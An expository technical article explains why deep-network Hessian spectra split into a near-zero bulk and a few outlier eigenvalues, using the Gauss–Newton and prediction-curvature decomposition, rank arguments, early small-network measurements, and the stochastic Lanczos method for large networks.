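# Bulk and outlier eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep networks, and their origin in gradient covariance and prediction curvature

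## The Hessian and its two parts

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to all its parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the network's current weights, and its set of eigenvalues is called its spectrum. In trained classifiers, almost all eigenvalues lie close to zero and form the bulk, while a few much larger positive ones, the outliers, are separated from the bulk by a visible gap. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) documented this pattern in networks with a few thousand parameters, and later work found it in networks with tens of millions.

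Wherever the Hessian exists, it is exactly the sum of two matrices. The Gauss–Newton term G contains only first derivatives of the network's outputs, and the averaged prediction Hessian E contains their second derivatives. Since 2018, researchers have attributed the outliers to G and most of the bulk to E. How far this attribution holds depends partly on facts that follow from the chain rule and some linear algebra alone.

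### Curvature along a direction

A network computes outputs from an input x using a long vector θ of M adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss L(θ) is the average, over n training examples, of a penalty ℓ for the mismatch between output and target. Its gradient ∇L is the vector of its M first derivatives and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. The Hessian, written Hess, is the M × M matrix whose entry (i, j) is the rate at which component i of the gradient changes as parameter j changes.

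Pick a direction, meaning a vector v of length one, and move a small distance t along it. The loss becomes approximately

L(θ) + t · vᵀ∇L + ½ t² · vᵀ Hess v

The curvature along v is vᵀ Hess v. An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so that Hess v = λv, and the curvature along it is the eigenvalue λ. Because Hess is symmetric, it has M mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues.

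The loss curves upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is zero, the loss has no quadratic term in that direction, though it may still change through higher-order terms. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. If some are zero and the rest are positive, the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether the point is a minimum. This is a problem for neural networks, whose Hessians have many zero eigenvalues.

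### The chain rule, applied twice

Start with a network that has a single output f. For one example the chain rule gives ∇ℓ = ℓ′(f) ∇f, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss in the output. Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again produces two terms:

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

The term with ℓ″ arises because the slope of the loss changes with the output, and the term with ℓ′ arises because the output's gradient changes with the parameters. Their averages over the training set are G and E, respectively, so Hess = G + E. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is the residual f − y.

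A classifier with C classes has C raw scores, its logits z₁ to z_C. Let J be the C × M matrix whose rows are the logit gradients. The same two steps give

G = average over examples of Jᵀ A J, where A = ∂²ℓ/∂z²

E = average over examples of ∑ (∂ℓ/∂z_c) ∇²z_c, summed over the logits c

The usual loss is softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / ∑ exp(z_k), and the loss is minus the log probability of the true class. Differentiating it once in the logits gives the slope p − y, where y is the vector with a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives the middle matrix

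A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

with p_c(1 − p_c) on the diagonal and −p_c p_k off it. The true label has dropped out of A altogether. It survives only in the slopes p − y, hence only in E.

In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) interpret G as the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its first-order expansion in the parameters, which makes the logits linear in θ. The remainder, E, corrects for the network's nonlinearity in its parameters, and they name it the Nonlinear Modeling Error. E is zero for a model that is linear in its parameters, such as logistic regression.

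### The sign and rank of G

The curvature of G along v is the average of uᵀAu, where u = Jv is the first-order change in the logits when the parameters move along v. With softmax cross-entropy,

uᵀAu = ∑ p_c u_c² − (∑ p_c u_c)²

which is the variance of the numbers u_c under the probabilities p_c. A variance cannot be negative, so neither can any eigenvalue of G. The general statement, which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves, is that G has no negative eigenvalues whenever the loss is convex in the outputs, whatever the network looks like. Every negative eigenvalue of Hess therefore requires E.

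G also has limited rank, meaning a limited number of nonzero eigenvalues. Each example adds a matrix of rank at most C, so n examples give at most nC. Papyan (2018), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, makes this visible by writing G as (1/n)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ has one row per parameter and only nC columns. For softmax the limit is slightly tighter, n(C − 1), because adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so a network of ten million parameters has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues in G and at least 9.55 million that are exactly zero. In those null directions the curvature of the loss is whatever E contributes. (The limit is empty for a language model whose training tokens times vocabulary outnumber its parameters.)

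The true rank can be far lower. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) computed it exactly for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, under squared loss. The rank is q(r + C − q), where r is the number of independent input dimensions and q is the smallest of r, C and the hidden-layer widths. With 784 independent input dimensions, 10 outputs and no hidden layer narrower than 10, the rank is 7,840, regardless of the training set's size.

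The choice of loss also affects G. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, trained networks with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example clears a set margin. Those examples contribute nothing to G, so its rank cannot exceed the number of examples that have not cleared the margin.

### When E shrinks

Each second derivative in E is weighted by the slope of the loss. If the network fits every example perfectly, all the slopes are zero and so is E. When the fit is imperfect, the size of E can still be bounded. For the squared loss summed over examples, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) states that the largest eigenvalue of E in absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute residuals times a constant that bounds the size of ∇²f on any single example. Kunstner, Balles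 and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a bound of the same kind for cross-entropy, with the slopes p − y in place of the residuals.

E can also be small when individual residuals are not, because their contributions may cancel in the average. Sagun and colleagues dropped E near a minimum by assuming that slopes and second derivatives are uncorrelated across examples. The cancellation is explicit in the linear networks of Singh and colleagues, where E depends on the data only through the average product of residual and input. At the best linear fit, that average is zero even if no single example is fit exactly.

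Small residuals make G dominate under the squared loss, because ℓ″ stays at 1 while ℓ′ goes to zero, but they do not always do so under cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and one logit, and the network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class. Then ℓ′ has size 0.01 and ℓ″ is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Both parts of the Hessian therefore shrink at the same rate as the probability approaches 1, and their ratio depends on how large ∇²f is relative to ∇f ∇fᵀ. G is smaller relative to E when the network is confidently wrong, because at probability 0.01 for the correct class ℓ″ is still 0.0099 but ℓ′ has size 0.99. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which softmax saturates on every example, so diag(p) − ppᵀ is zero and the Hessian consists of E alone.

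### Why E has zero trace in a ReLU network

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a plain ReLU network, the layers run in sequence and share no weights. If no unit's input is exactly zero, small changes to the weights don't change which units are active, and each logit is a sum over paths that run from an input coordinate through active units to the logit. Each path contributes the input value times the weights along it, one from each layer. (Biases start shorter paths, to which the same argument applies.) Differentiating such a product twice with respect to weights in the same layer gives zero, because the product contains only one weight from that layer, to the first power.

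So the block of E that belongs to any single layer is zero, and E consists entirely of interactions between different layers. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, derived the same result by computing each layer's own block of the Hessian with a backward recursion. Each step of the recursion adds a term containing the second derivative of the activation function. For piecewise-linear activations that term is zero, which leaves the recursion for G. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) relies on the same fact to treat the Gauss–Newton form of a layer's block as exact.

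The diagonal of E lies inside those blocks, so E has zero trace, and Hess and G have the same trace. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so E must have eigenvalues of both signs unless it is the zero matrix. Botev and colleagues concluded that the eigenvalues of the Hessian cannot all be negative, so such a network has no smooth strict local maxima.

Zero trace means that the eigenvalues sum to zero, but the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues can still differ. With only two layers of weights, the numbers are equal, because the nonzero eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with two zero diagonal blocks come in pairs ±s. For deeper ReLU networks on random data, Geiger and colleagues argued that the spectrum of E should still be symmetric, and they measured a symmetric spectrum in fully connected networks of up to five hidden layers, on random data and on handwritten digits. With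 tanh, a smooth activation to which the layer argument does not apply, about 43% of the eigenvalues were negative. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same zero diagonal blocks in convolutional networks, where about half of the nonzero eigenvalues of E were negative.

The negative eigenvalues of E can rule out bad minima, where a smooth network stops at nonzero loss. If the number of negative eigenvalues exceeds the rank of G, some direction lies both in the null space of G and in the span of E's negative eigenvectors. Along that direction, G contributes nothing and E contributes negative curvature, so the point is not a minimum. When a fraction 0.43 of E's eigenvalues are negative, Geiger and colleagues' inequality rules out such minima once the parameters outnumber the training examples by more than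 about 2.3 to 1. This assumes that the fraction stays constant as networks grow.

The computed Hessian of a ReLU network leaves out the kinks in the loss. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) writes out the second derivatives of a network with one hidden layer, which include a Dirac delta, a spike of infinite height and unit area, wherever a unit's input is exactly zero. Software replaces this spike with zero. Geiger and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the number of directions in which the loss had a kink was 21–25% of the number of parameters, and about 10% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were still negative. They left open whether the negative eigenvalues remained because kinks held the network in place along directions where the computed Hessian shows downward curvature, or because training had not finished.

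Dauphin and colleagues showed that the missing curvature has practical effects. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation of similar shape for which the diagonal of E is not zero. On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network reached 76.8% accuracy with either activation. They then penalised the size of the gradient, which makes each training step depend on the Hessian. As the penalty grew to 0.1, GELU networks improved and ReLU networks got worse. Giving ReLU an artificial smooth second derivative, or removing GELU's, changed how well the penalty worked, which is fair evidence that E caused the difference.

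### A network with two parameters

The smallest example with all of these features is f = a·b·x, a linear network with two layers of one weight each. With a single training example x = y = 1 and squared loss, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient of the output is (b, a), and its only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1. G has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. E has zeros on the diagonal and the residual ab − 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are ±(ab − 1). Their sum, Hess, has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal.

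When a = b, both parts have the same eigenvectors: (1, 1), along which the weights grow together, and (1, −1), along which one grows as the other shrinks. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is then the sum of the two parts' eigenvalues for the same eigenvector.

| Point | Loss | Direction | G | E | Hess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.490 | (1, 1) | 0.02 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| a = b = 0.1 | 0.490 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
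| a = b = 1.1 | 0.022 | (1, 1) | 2.42 | 0.21 | 2.63 |
| a = b = 1.1 | 0.022 | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| a = b = 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a = b = 1 | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Near the origin the Hessian is nearly all E, and its largest eigenvalue, 0.99, comes from E rather than G. A large positive eigenvalue therefore does not necessarily come from the Gauss–Newton term. Vysogorets and colleagues showed that if all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases are multiplied by α and the predicted probabilities are held fixed, G scales as α^(2L−2) and E as α^(L−2). Here L = 2, so reducing the weights from 1 to 0.1 shrinks G a hundredfold but does not change the second derivative inside E.

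At a = b = 1.1 the fit is good, and the Hessian has the familiar pattern of a large eigenvalue that comes mostly from G and a small negative one that comes entirely from E. At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect, E is zero, and one direction has zero curvature. The loss still rises along that direction, reaching ½s⁴ at (1 + s, 1 − s). It stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, where one weight grows by the same factor as the other shrinks.

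The determinant of Hess is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative whenever ab > 1. Points with a negative eigenvalue therefore lie arbitrarily close to the minimum, with arbitrarily small loss. *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (2026) treats the general case, where G can equal the Hessian at every global minimum while nearby low-loss points have curvature of both signs. For models with more parameters than examples, it also bounds how negative the curvature can get. Let γ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G, δ the largest absolute eigenvalue of E, and −k the most negative curvature of E within the null directions of G. Then every eigenvalue of G + E is at least −½(√(γ² + 4γk + 4δ²) − γ). At a = b = 1.1, with γ = 2.42 and k = δ = 0.21, this bound is −0.21, which equals the smallest eigenvalue.

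The eigenvalues of G and E rarely add so neatly, so attributing a Hessian eigenvalue to either part requires caution. At a = 2, b = 0.25, G has eigenvalues 4.0625 and 0, E has ±0.5, and Hess has 4 and 0.0625. No pairing of the eigenvalues of G and E adds up to those of Hess, because G and E no longer have the same eigenvectors. By Weyl's inequality, however, when the eigenvalues of Hess and G are each sorted by size, each eigenvalue of Hess always differs from the corresponding one of G by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. An eigenvalue of G much larger than any in E therefore appears in the Hessian almost unchanged, while one smaller than E's may be impossible to distinguish among the Hessian's other eigenvalues.

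### G, the Fisher matrix, Σ and covariance

Early papers call G the "covariance of gradients", a name that invites confusion with at least three other matrices.

The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, taken over the training inputs with each label drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. Under softmax cross-entropy, the gradient for a drawn label c is Jᵀ(p − e_c), where e_c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Averaging (p − e_c)(p − e_c)ᵀ with weights p_c gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, the middle matrix of G, so the Fisher matrix equals G for this loss. The two are also equal for squared loss if the output is treated as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, but they can differ for other losses.

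The loss-gradient second moment Σ is the average outer product of the training gradients, which use the true labels. Its formula is similar to that of G, but the two can weight the same example differently. Suppose there are two classes and one logit, and the network gives the correct class probability 0.9. The weight on ∇f ∇fᵀ is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in G and 0.1² = 0.01 in Σ. If the correct class is instead the one with probability 0.1, the weight is still 0.09 in G but 0.81 in Σ. Over many examples with these predicted probabilities, the average weights agree only if the more probable class is correct exactly 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A network that has memorised its training set is right far more often than that, so Σ falls well below G.

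Machine-learning papers often call Σ the "empirical Fisher", although Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians use that phrase for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher matrix. Some papers have used Σ as a stand-in for the Hessian. Σ does fit the definition of a Gauss–Newton matrix if one splits the chain rule at the probability of the true class instead of at the logits, and this has been offered as a defence. But a Gauss–Newton matrix is usually trusted because the remainder it neglects vanishes at a perfect fit. With this split the remainder does not vanish, because the outer function is −log b, whose slope is −1 even when the probability b has reached 1.

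The true covariance of the loss gradients is Σ minus the outer product of the average gradient with itself, so it equals Σ only at a critical point. In G, the term −ppᵀ removes a weighted mean over the logits of each example, but nothing removes the means across examples, and those means explain the number of outliers. Papyan therefore insists that G is a second moment of logit gradients, neither a covariance nor a second moment of loss gradients. As Papyan (2020) explains in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, G averages over the gradients for every label an example might have had, weighted by the predicted probabilities, whereas Σ contains only the gradient for the label it did have.

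In the two-parameter network at a = b = 1.1, G and the Fisher matrix both have a largest eigenvalue of 2.42. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.21² × 2.42, or about 0.107. The covariance of the loss gradients is zero because there is only one example.

### The letter H

Notation is a trap of its own, because H can stand for the whole Hessian or for either of its parts.

| Work | Symbol for G | Symbol for E | Symbol for the whole Hessian |
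|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan, 2018 | G | H | Hess |
| Vysogorets and colleagues | script G | script H | H |
| Geiger and colleagues | H₀ | H with subscript p | H |
| Singh and colleagues, 2021 | H with subscript o | H with subscript f | H with subscript L |
| Dauphin and colleagues | GN | NME | H |
| Kunstner and colleagues | G | R | ∇²L |
| *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* | H | none | ∇²φ |

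G is also called the "outer-product Hessian" and E the "functional Hessian", with the subscripts o and f. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) still uses these names. Papyan originally wrote H for the second-derivative part but had changed to E by 2020, so any statement in his earlier paper that the bulk comes from H refers to E.

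## First measurements on small networks, 2016–2017

Researchers first studied the Hessian's eigenvalues to find out why training was slow. If the loss is quadratic near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. That distance grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size for the whole network, and steps that small make slow progress in directions of low curvature.

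Around 1990, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, calculated the spectrum for a single linear unit, whose Hessian under squared loss is the average outer product of its input vectors. If the unit has M weights and only n training examples, with n less than M, M − n eigenvalues are zero. Inputs with a nonzero mean also produce one isolated eigenvalue that grows in proportion to M. With 100 independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and plenty of data, one eigenvalue is about 25.1 and the other 99 are about 0.083. The largest safe step is therefore about 300 times smaller than it would be without the large eigenvalue, which can be removed by subtracting the mean from each input.

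In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter estimated the largest eigenvalue for multilayer networks from pairs of gradients, without building the Hessian. The inverse of this eigenvalue was close to the best learning rate. They computed the full Hessian of a digit-recognition network with 1,278 parameters only to check the estimate. They thought the largest eigenvalue depended mainly on the architecture, the initial weights and simple statistics of the inputs.

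Other researchers studied the shape of minima. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such minima correspond to simple networks that overfit less. By 2016 many researchers pictured the bottom of the loss as a set of isolated basins, some wide and some narrow. That year, Nitish Keskar and colleagues argued that training with large batches leads to narrow basins and worse performance on new data.

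However, the width of a minimum is hard to define. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the symmetries of ReLU networks to argue that most notions of flatness cannot explain generalisation. The same problem arises in the two-parameter network f = a·b·x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function with zero loss, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

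### Exact spectra in 2016

In *Singularity of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian instead of only the largest. A matrix is singular if it has at least one zero eigenvalue, and these Hessians had a great many at or near zero. Adding hidden units sharpened the concentration at zero. Replacing the digits with random patterns changed the spectrum both before and after training.

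A simpler experiment used points in the plane, drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The five networks had 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters, consistent with two hidden layers of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 units each, respectively. At the end of training, two eigenvalues were separate from the rest, and increasing the network size only added eigenvalues at or near zero.

They then made the task harder by widening the clusters until they overlapped, and the top two eigenvalues grew significantly. To rule out chance, they had trained the network 5,000 times from different starting points, and the growth exceeded the variation among those runs. They concluded that the data determine the outliers and the architecture determines the bulk.

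The cluster experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of how well the network fits it. Overlapping clusters lead to less confident predictions. With two classes and one logit, an example's weight in G is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.0099 to 0.16 when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.8. The outliers could therefore grow about sixteenfold even if the logit gradients stayed the same.

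### Counting outliers in 2017

The follow-up by Sagun and colleagues began with a network of about 5,000 parameters and two hidden layers. Almost all of the Hessian's eigenvalues were at or near zero, both at a random starting point and after gradient descent, so the loss was flat in most directions even before training.

The main test of the link between the outliers and the data used k Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, one for each class, with k equal to 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. The networks had two hidden layers of 30 units and k outputs, or 4,022 to 5,510 parameters in total. The expected number of outliers was about k, because examples from the same cluster should have similar output gradients. If those gradients were identical within each cluster, only k different directions would enter G. In the plotted ReLU runs, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap was exactly k.

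The appendix gives a less tidy result. It compares several ways of counting eigenvalues, because a person looking at the plot could place the gap in more than one position. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the count above the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, and the second is the count above a threshold set by looking for a bend in the plot. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.

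| Network and training | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, gradient descent | 2 / – | 2 / – | 2 / – | 3 / – | – |
| ReLU, gradient descent | 3 / 2 | 6 / 5 | 11 / 10 | 4 / 21 | 50 / 49 |
| ReLU, SGD | 3 / 2 | 6 / 7 | 2 / 15 | 2 / 21 | 50 / 49 |
| ReLU, SGD, clusters with ten times the covariance | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 9 | 20 / 19 | 50 / 49 |

With ReLU, the threshold count was within one of the number of classes, k, in 13 of 15 runs, and the gap count was within one of k in 11. The threshold left some room for choice, since it ranged from 0.002 to 0.015 between experiments. With tanh, the gap count barely changed as k rose from 2 to 20, and the appendix lists no threshold. These results suggest that the ReLU networks had about as many outliers as classes, while the tanh networks had no such pattern.

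### Larger networks, larger batches and negative eigenvalues

To test the effect of network size, Sagun and colleagues fixed 1,000 MNIST images and trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, using the same step size and number of steps. The networks had from 7,960 to 55,660 parameters, according to an earlier version of the paper. The 120 largest eigenvalues followed nearly the same curve in all four networks. The number of small negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

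These results support a conjecture that the 2017 paper adopted from the 2016 one: adding parameters while keeping the data fixed only enlarges the bulk, and changing the data while keeping the number of parameters fixed affects only the outliers. The conjecture is imprecise because neither paper defined dataset complexity. The tests of network size also varied only layer width, but depth matters too, at least in deep linear networks, where *Depth, Not Data* derives a gap that grows with depth even for perfectly balanced data.

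The training algorithm also affected the size of the outliers. On 1,000 MNIST images, a small convolutional network trained with batches of 512 ended with larger outliers than one trained with batches of 10, but the same number of them. Both runs had the same learning rate and number of steps. Matching passes through the data instead would have been misleading, because one pass takes 100 steps with batches of 10 but only about two with batches of 512. The larger outliers agree with Keskar's finding that large batches lead to sharper minima, and they show that the data alone don't determine the size of the outliers.

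Some eigenvalues were still negative long after the loss had largely stopped improving, so training had not reached a strict local minimum. These negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the outliers. For the four MNIST networks, the eigenvalues plotted in the earlier version by Sagun and colleagues range from about −0.00007 to about 0.08. The 2017 paper suggests that convergence to a minimum might take exponentially long and would matter little for test performance.

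### The rank argument for the bulk

To explain why so many eigenvalues are near zero, Sagun and colleagues split the Hessian into G and E, a decomposition they credited to *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), among others. They argued that E can be ignored near a minimum and that G must have many zero eigenvalues.

The argument for ignoring E assumes that the slopes of the loss are uncorrelated with the outputs' second derivatives, so that their products cancel in the average. For instance, two examples might have slopes of 0.1 and −0.1. If the outputs have curvature 5 along some direction for both examples, the contributions to E are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. If the curvatures are instead 5 and −5, both contributions are 0.5, and they average to 0.5.

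Without correlation, E equals the average slope times the average second derivative, so for E to vanish the average slope must be zero as well. The average slope is zero at any critical point of a network with a bias added directly to its output, because it equals the derivative of the loss with respect to that bias.

Once E vanishes, the Hessian equals G. With one output per example, G has rank at most n, so at least M − n of its M eigenvalues are zero. For the MNIST network with 55,660 parameters and 1,000 training images, at least 54,660 eigenvalues are zero, or 98% of the spectrum.

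With ten logits and softmax cross-entropy, however, the limit on the rank is 9n, so the guarantee is much weaker, and for the smallest of the four networks there is no guarantee.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Guaranteed zeros, one output | Guaranteed zeros, ten logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,960 | 6,960 | 0 |
| 30 | 23,860 | 22,860 | 14,860 |
| 50 | 39,760 | 38,760 | 30,760 |
| 70 | 55,660 | 54,660 | 46,660 |

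The 2017 paper gets a single output for classification by taking f to be the probability of the true class. This choice restores the bound M − n, but for Σ instead of G. It also undermines the argument for dropping the remainder, because the average slope can never be zero with this split.

The rank argument explains only part of what they observed, even where it applies. The eigenvalues were already near zero at random starting points, where there is no reason to ignore E. Sagun and colleagues also reported in the earlier version that the Hessian remained highly singular when M was comparable to n, so that M − n was small or negative. They suggested that redundancy in the data reduces the rank of G further. Later work offers other explanations. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the bulk to weakly broken symmetries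 of the network. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives a limit for linear networks that depends on layer width and not on the number of examples.

Neither 2017 version measured E separately. The Hessian's negative eigenvalues, which only E can produce, were tiny, so Sagun and colleagues inferred that E was tiny too, unless its positive and negative eigenvalues differed greatly in size. But G can only raise eigenvalues, so it may cancel negative curvature in E wherever the two overlap. E could also be negligible next to the outliers and still account for most of the bulk, where all the eigenvalues are small. The assumption that slopes and second derivatives are uncorrelated therefore needed a direct test. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) later found that E was never negligible compared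 with G.

### One basin or many

If nearly every direction is flat, the idea that minima lie in isolated basins becomes doubtful. A basin is a region around a minimum that gradient descent cannot leave without first going uphill. Two solutions lie in the same basin if some path between them crosses no barrier (a stretch of higher loss).

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun first trained two networks from the same random weights, one with gradient descent and one with SGD, and evaluated the loss along the straight line between them as training went on. The loss along this line stayed flat even as the networks moved apart. When the two networks had independent starting points, the loss along the line also fell during training, but it was less flat.

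In their 2017 experiment on the dispute over batch size, Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without momentum, dropout or batch normalisation. They took 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, then another 25,000 with batches of 32 at the same learning rate. After the switch, the loss jumped and accuracy dropped, as if the network were leaving one basin for another. It settled at a solution about 1% more accurate than the first, but there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the two solutions.

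They explained the jump using the Hessian's spectrum. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and they expected this noise to push the weights mainly along the outlier directions, where the loss rises steeply. The loss could therefore increase while the weights stayed in the same basin. They inferred that small-batch training need not lead to a different, wider basin, and that other solutions that seem separate might also belong to one large flat region.

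The experiment supports the first inference better than the second. The small-batch run started from the large-batch solution, so the two solutions were related. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights moves a network to a distant point in weight space without changing its function, so two independently trained networks can seem to have a barrier between them merely because their units are in a different order. The starting point was chosen to avoid this problem, but as a result the experiment doesn't show whether independently trained solutions are connected.

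### The limits of small networks

The exact method does not extend to networks of practical size. A Hessian has M² entries, which is about 3 billion for the largest of the MNIST networks and nearly 800 trillion for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Storing the VGG11 Hessian in single precision would take about 3 petabytes, so the CIFAR-10 experiment compared losses along a line instead of computing a spectrum.

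Papyan considered it highly unclear whether the pattern would hold in such networks. The MNIST spectra had used a thousand images, whereas full training sets contain tens of thousands or more. No one had yet compared the spectra of G and E in a trained network of this kind, which was the only way to find out which of them produced the bulk.

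## Measuring the whole spectrum of large networks, from 2018

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a method from numerical analysis, makes it possible to compare the spectra of G and E in a large network without building either matrix. It estimates the density of a matrix's eigenvalues from a modest number of products of the matrix with vectors. Each vector has one entry per parameter, so for VGG11 it takes up 112 megabytes, compared with 3 petabytes for the Hessian. The method also avoids a full eigenvalue computation, which takes on the order of M³ operations, or more than 10²² for VGG11. Papyan applied it to networks of this size in 2018, and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao did so at about the same time in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019).

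### Products with Hess, G and E

To compute Hess v for a fixed vector v, the computer first obtains the gradient ∇L with an ordinary backward pass. It then takes the dot product ∇L · v, a single number, and differentiates it with respect to the parameters in a second backward pass. The result is exact up to rounding, and the whole procedure takes as much computation as a few gradients. Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994.

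In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Its dot product with v = (1, 0) is ab² − b, which has derivatives b² and 2ab − 1 with respect to a and b. At a = b = 1.1, these derivatives are (1.21, 1.42), the first column of the Hessian.

A product with G alone takes three stages for each example, because G is the average of JᵀAJ:

1. Compute u = Jv, the first-order change in the logits.
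2. Multiply u by A. For softmax cross-entropy, this replaces each u_c with p_c(u_c − ū), where ū is the mean of the entries of u under the predicted probabilities.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ with an ordinary backward pass.

The calculation uses no second derivatives of the network. Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019), in *Deep Curvature Suite*, estimate that it takes about as much computation as two backward passes. On VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million parameters, a Lanczos step took them 26.5 seconds with G and 27.9 seconds with the Hessian.

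E then needs no separate code, because Ev = Hess v − Gv. In the small example, Gv is (1.21, 1.21), which leaves (0, 0.21) for Ev. The subtraction has to be repeated for every product, because the eigenvalues of G and E don't generally add up to those of Hess. It loses some precision when Ev is much smaller than Gv. Single precision carries about seven digits, so if Ev is a thousandth the size of Gv, only about four of its digits are reliable.

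### From products to a spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature works the same way for Hess, G and E. For the Hessian, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw a random vector with M independent Gaussian entries and scale it to length one. Call it w₁.
2. Compute Hess w₁, remove its component along w₁, and scale the remainder to length one to get w₂. Compute Hess w₂, remove its components along w₁ and w₂, and continue until there have been m products. This is the Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950.
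3. Collect the numbers wᵢᵀ Hess wⱼ in a small m × m matrix T. Only its diagonal and the entries next to the diagonal are nonzero.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T. The eigenvalues are the nodes, also known as Ritz values. The weight of each node is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights sum to one.
5. Replace each node with a narrow Gaussian bump whose area is the node's weight, and add up the bumps.
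6. Repeat with new random vectors and average the curves.

The weights have this form because w₁, the random starting vector, is the first vector of the basis in which T is expressed. The first entry of an eigenvector of T is therefore its overlap with w₁. A random vector's squared overlap with each of the Hessian's M eigenvectors averages 1/M, so a group of eigenvalues receives a weight close to its share of the spectrum. For a given starting vector, the m nodes and weights also reproduce the weighted averages of λ, λ² and every higher power up to λ^(2m−1), which is the most that any rule with m nodes can guarantee.

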